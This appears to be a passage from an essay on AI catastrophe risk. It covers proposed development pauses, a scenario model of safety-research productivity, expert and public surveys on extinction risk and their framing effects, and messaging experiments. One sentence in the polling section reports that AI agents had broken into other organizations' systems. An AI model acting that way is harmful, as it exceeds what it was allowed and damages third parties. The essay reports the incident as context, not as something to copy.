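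The main new idea is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. That period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports a six-week delay to the company's next model and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work.

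Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and thinks the company should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. Over the same six generations, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from legislation would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals may overstate the delay, since companies could still do other research while they waited.

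Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want to keep options open without slowing AI now. They would avoid heavy regulation in the short term but build up the government's ability to regulate well, in case the need becomes clear. Their approach avoids many of the harms on Bostrom's list. But a government that waits for clear evidence has to get it and act on it before the irreversible step, and doing so becomes harder as AI development accelerates.

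### How much safety a month buys

The proposals that rely on extra time for research all assume that the research makes AI much safer. Gan calculates how productive that research would have to be for a government to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. His scenario builds on the AI Futures Project's example and is not a forecast.

The three companies together are allowed to create a risk of just under 5% a month. Without any safety research, keeping the final model running would be about 57 times as risky as that limit allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The companies have 30 months before the deadline, the original 18 plus a year of delay, but they also have to develop the AI in that time.

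Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety. Computing power quadruples during that year, so developers can then follow their original schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, while the rest still goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30. Both promises hold even if research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and his figures of an 8% risk and a 13% loss to customers are for that case. If research is known to be more productive, versions with a smaller loss to customers are possible.

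| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out, relative to Gan's estimate | Can it promise both limits? | Five-year loss to customers | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The estimate is poorly supported. Gan assumed that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as regulation does in the AI Futures Project's example, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety work would then have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 2.9 months per halving follows from that figure and the assumption that using 20 times as much computing power makes safety research less than three times as fast. If research achieved nothing, one version of the minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points,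 because companies would spend longer with dangerous models.

The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If half the knowledge loses its value as AI becomes more capable, even Gan's full estimate of productivity is too low for both of the plan's promises to hold.

The best time to pause depends partly on how productive safety research is at each stage. Bostrom prefers a late pause, when researchers can study the finished system. In Gan's basic scenario, a one-year pause with extra safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Near the end, a pause does more harm than good because the newest model is so dangerous to keep running. A company could switch that model off, but would lose its help with the research. If later research is three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades,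 the best time to pause is about halfway, though this lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Better measurements would therefore be valuable even if they did not make any AI safer. In Gan's scenario, if a government could rule out values below his estimate, instead of having to allow for one as low as 69% of it, the cost to customers would fall by about two thirds. The outside evaluators who already work with AI companies could help collect the evidence, but the AI Futures Project points out that one of them, METR, did not put a number on the risk in a recent report.

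## What surveys and experiments show about the two framings

Nobody has measured the risk of an AI catastrophe, so many of the probabilities in this debate come from asking AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Economists including Jones have used its results.

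### Hope and worry in the same people

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each researcher then assigned probabilities to long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and one in ten gave them at least a 25% chance. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%.

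Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

These answers are forecasts and don't show which framing a researcher would choose. Someone who expects a 70% chance of a good future and a 5% chance of extinction could choose either one. In the ten-year example, two people weighed the same two risks, and one favored launching while the other favored waiting because they disagreed about whose welfare counts.

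The researchers also disagreed about speed. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, combines the two framings. It begins with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and then raises the risk that AI will advance faster than people can control it.

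### How much an estimate of 5% is worth

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
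| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a particular cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

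The choice between median and mean also matters. In the first row, the mean is about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The mean is the better choice for someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants an expected value. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 7.1%. The median estimate is below that limit, and the mean is more than double it.

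Other changes in wording had even larger effects. The AI researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are probably more used to small probabilities, but some of those who wrote 5% may just have meant "unlikely".

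People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. He complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger, Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

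AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds to such critics in an *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the median was not due to people already committed to worrying about AI, but it does not address Dietterich's complaint about the questions.

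In less careful surveys, the results can certainly depend on who answers. Organizers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard almost the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

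Knowledge of AI safety is also hard to separate from concern about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Learning the arguments might change their minds, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them.

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but researchers have one for predicting what AI can do, and it includes some large errors. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven less than three years later, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*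 (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts still gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040.

Forecasters have done better over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions for 2025, which were about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. None of this shows whether 5% is too high or too low. Faster progress brings the benefits sooner too, but it leaves less time for safety research.

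### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison. Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the three extinction questions. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the human researchers' did. Language models learn from what people write, probably including articles about these surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

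A larger survey, by a team at University College London, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't necessarily contradict Grace and colleagues, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something they consider almost certain. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts puts the London team's response rate at only 4%.

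Experts gave much higher probabilities in a study from late 2025, mainly because they were considering smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over several rounds. They saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for 18 of the risks if nothing changed, and for five if practical precautions were taken. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

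AI researchers may have become more cautious about the pace of AI development. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% preferred a slower pace, but that survey did not offer stopping as an option, so the two figures are not clear evidence of a trend.

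Most of these surveys don't measure how much risk people would accept, which Jones and Bostrom try to calculate. One exception is a survey of American national security professionals, nearly half of whom had worked for the Department of Defense. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that for a majority of them, the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

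### Where optimists and pessimists part

Better evidence could reduce disagreement if people differ mostly about facts and forecasts, but it would help much less if they differ about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which by analyzing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work and made the final choice. Two people also checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted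 each other.

The models traced these contradictions to root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table's last column shows how common each kind of claim was in the speakers' arguments.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
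| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| What words mean | 4.1% | 5.5% |

About 85% of the root disagreements were about how the world is, how it works or what will happen, and only 11% were about values. The speakers relied heavily on current facts but rarely disagreed about them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are a typical optimist and pessimist. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can develop defenses along the way and recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance. Their disagreement closely resembles the dispute over whether lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones.

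Podcast guests may not be typical experts, and the 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions. The method might also miss some value disagreements, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. The method can find value disagreements where they are common, since they made up about a third of the disagreements about AI companions.

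However, values could still matter a lot when people choose between the two framings. The guests were mostly arguing about whether a catastrophe is likely or avoidable. A guest who thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible doesn't have to say how large a risk would be acceptable in exchange for a cure for aging, or how much future generations count. If the guests came to agree on a 10% risk, disagreements about these questions might become much more prominent.

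### What the public would trade

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters all worded the question differently, which may explain much of the range.

A Politico poll came closest to setting the two framings against each other. Public First conducted it online among 2,064 adults on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Kamala Harris voters (58%) were more likely than Trump voters (44%) to favor a pause.

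In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Others may have chosen a pause because they found today's AI good enough, regardless of their views on extinction. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

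The Associated Press and the research organization NORC found a similar pattern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

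The timing probably raised these numbers. AI agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems, and Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown. Days before the Politico poll, CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. Opinion might change again after a few quiet months or a major medical discovery.

These polls can't show how dangerous AI is, because most respondents have no special knowledge of it. They are more relevant to Häggström's demand for majority consent, because he thinks the public's wishes count even if experts disagree. But neither the Politico nor the AP question gave figures for the risk and benefit being traded, so his guess that most people would refuse even a small risk of death for a much longer life is still untested.

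### Which message persuades

Even if the risk framing is correct, talking about extinction might be a poor way to win support for alignment research. Some critics also fear that such talk distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it does in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

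The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which was greater throughout. The sample was large enough that Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed even a small drop. But they measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. One issue could still crowd out another in newspapers, which have limited space, or among legislators, who have limited time.

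Some campaigners have concluded that they shouldn't lead with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Even if that sample had been split between only two messages, the margin of error on the difference in support would have been about six percentage points, so a modest advantage for one message could easily be due to chance. They also compared only one kind of danger with another, so the test doesn't show whether hopeful messages would do better than either.

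Research on health offers a rough analogy. In *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) combined the results of 94 studies that compared messages about the benefits of acting with messages about the costs of not acting. Messages about benefits were slightly better at getting people to take steps to prevent illness, such as exercising or quitting smoking. The correlation was 0.083, so the choice of message accounted for less than 1% of the variation in behavior. Gallagher and Updegraff found no difference between the two kinds of message in their effects on people's attitudes, their intentions, or whether they got tested for disease.

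Smokers who read such a message can act on it by themselves and expect to benefit personally, whereas voters who read about alignment can do little except support a policy, and experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Even a large effect on smokers would therefore be weak evidence about how to talk to voters, and no evidence about whether the benefits of AI or its dangers should carry more weight in deciding when to launch it.
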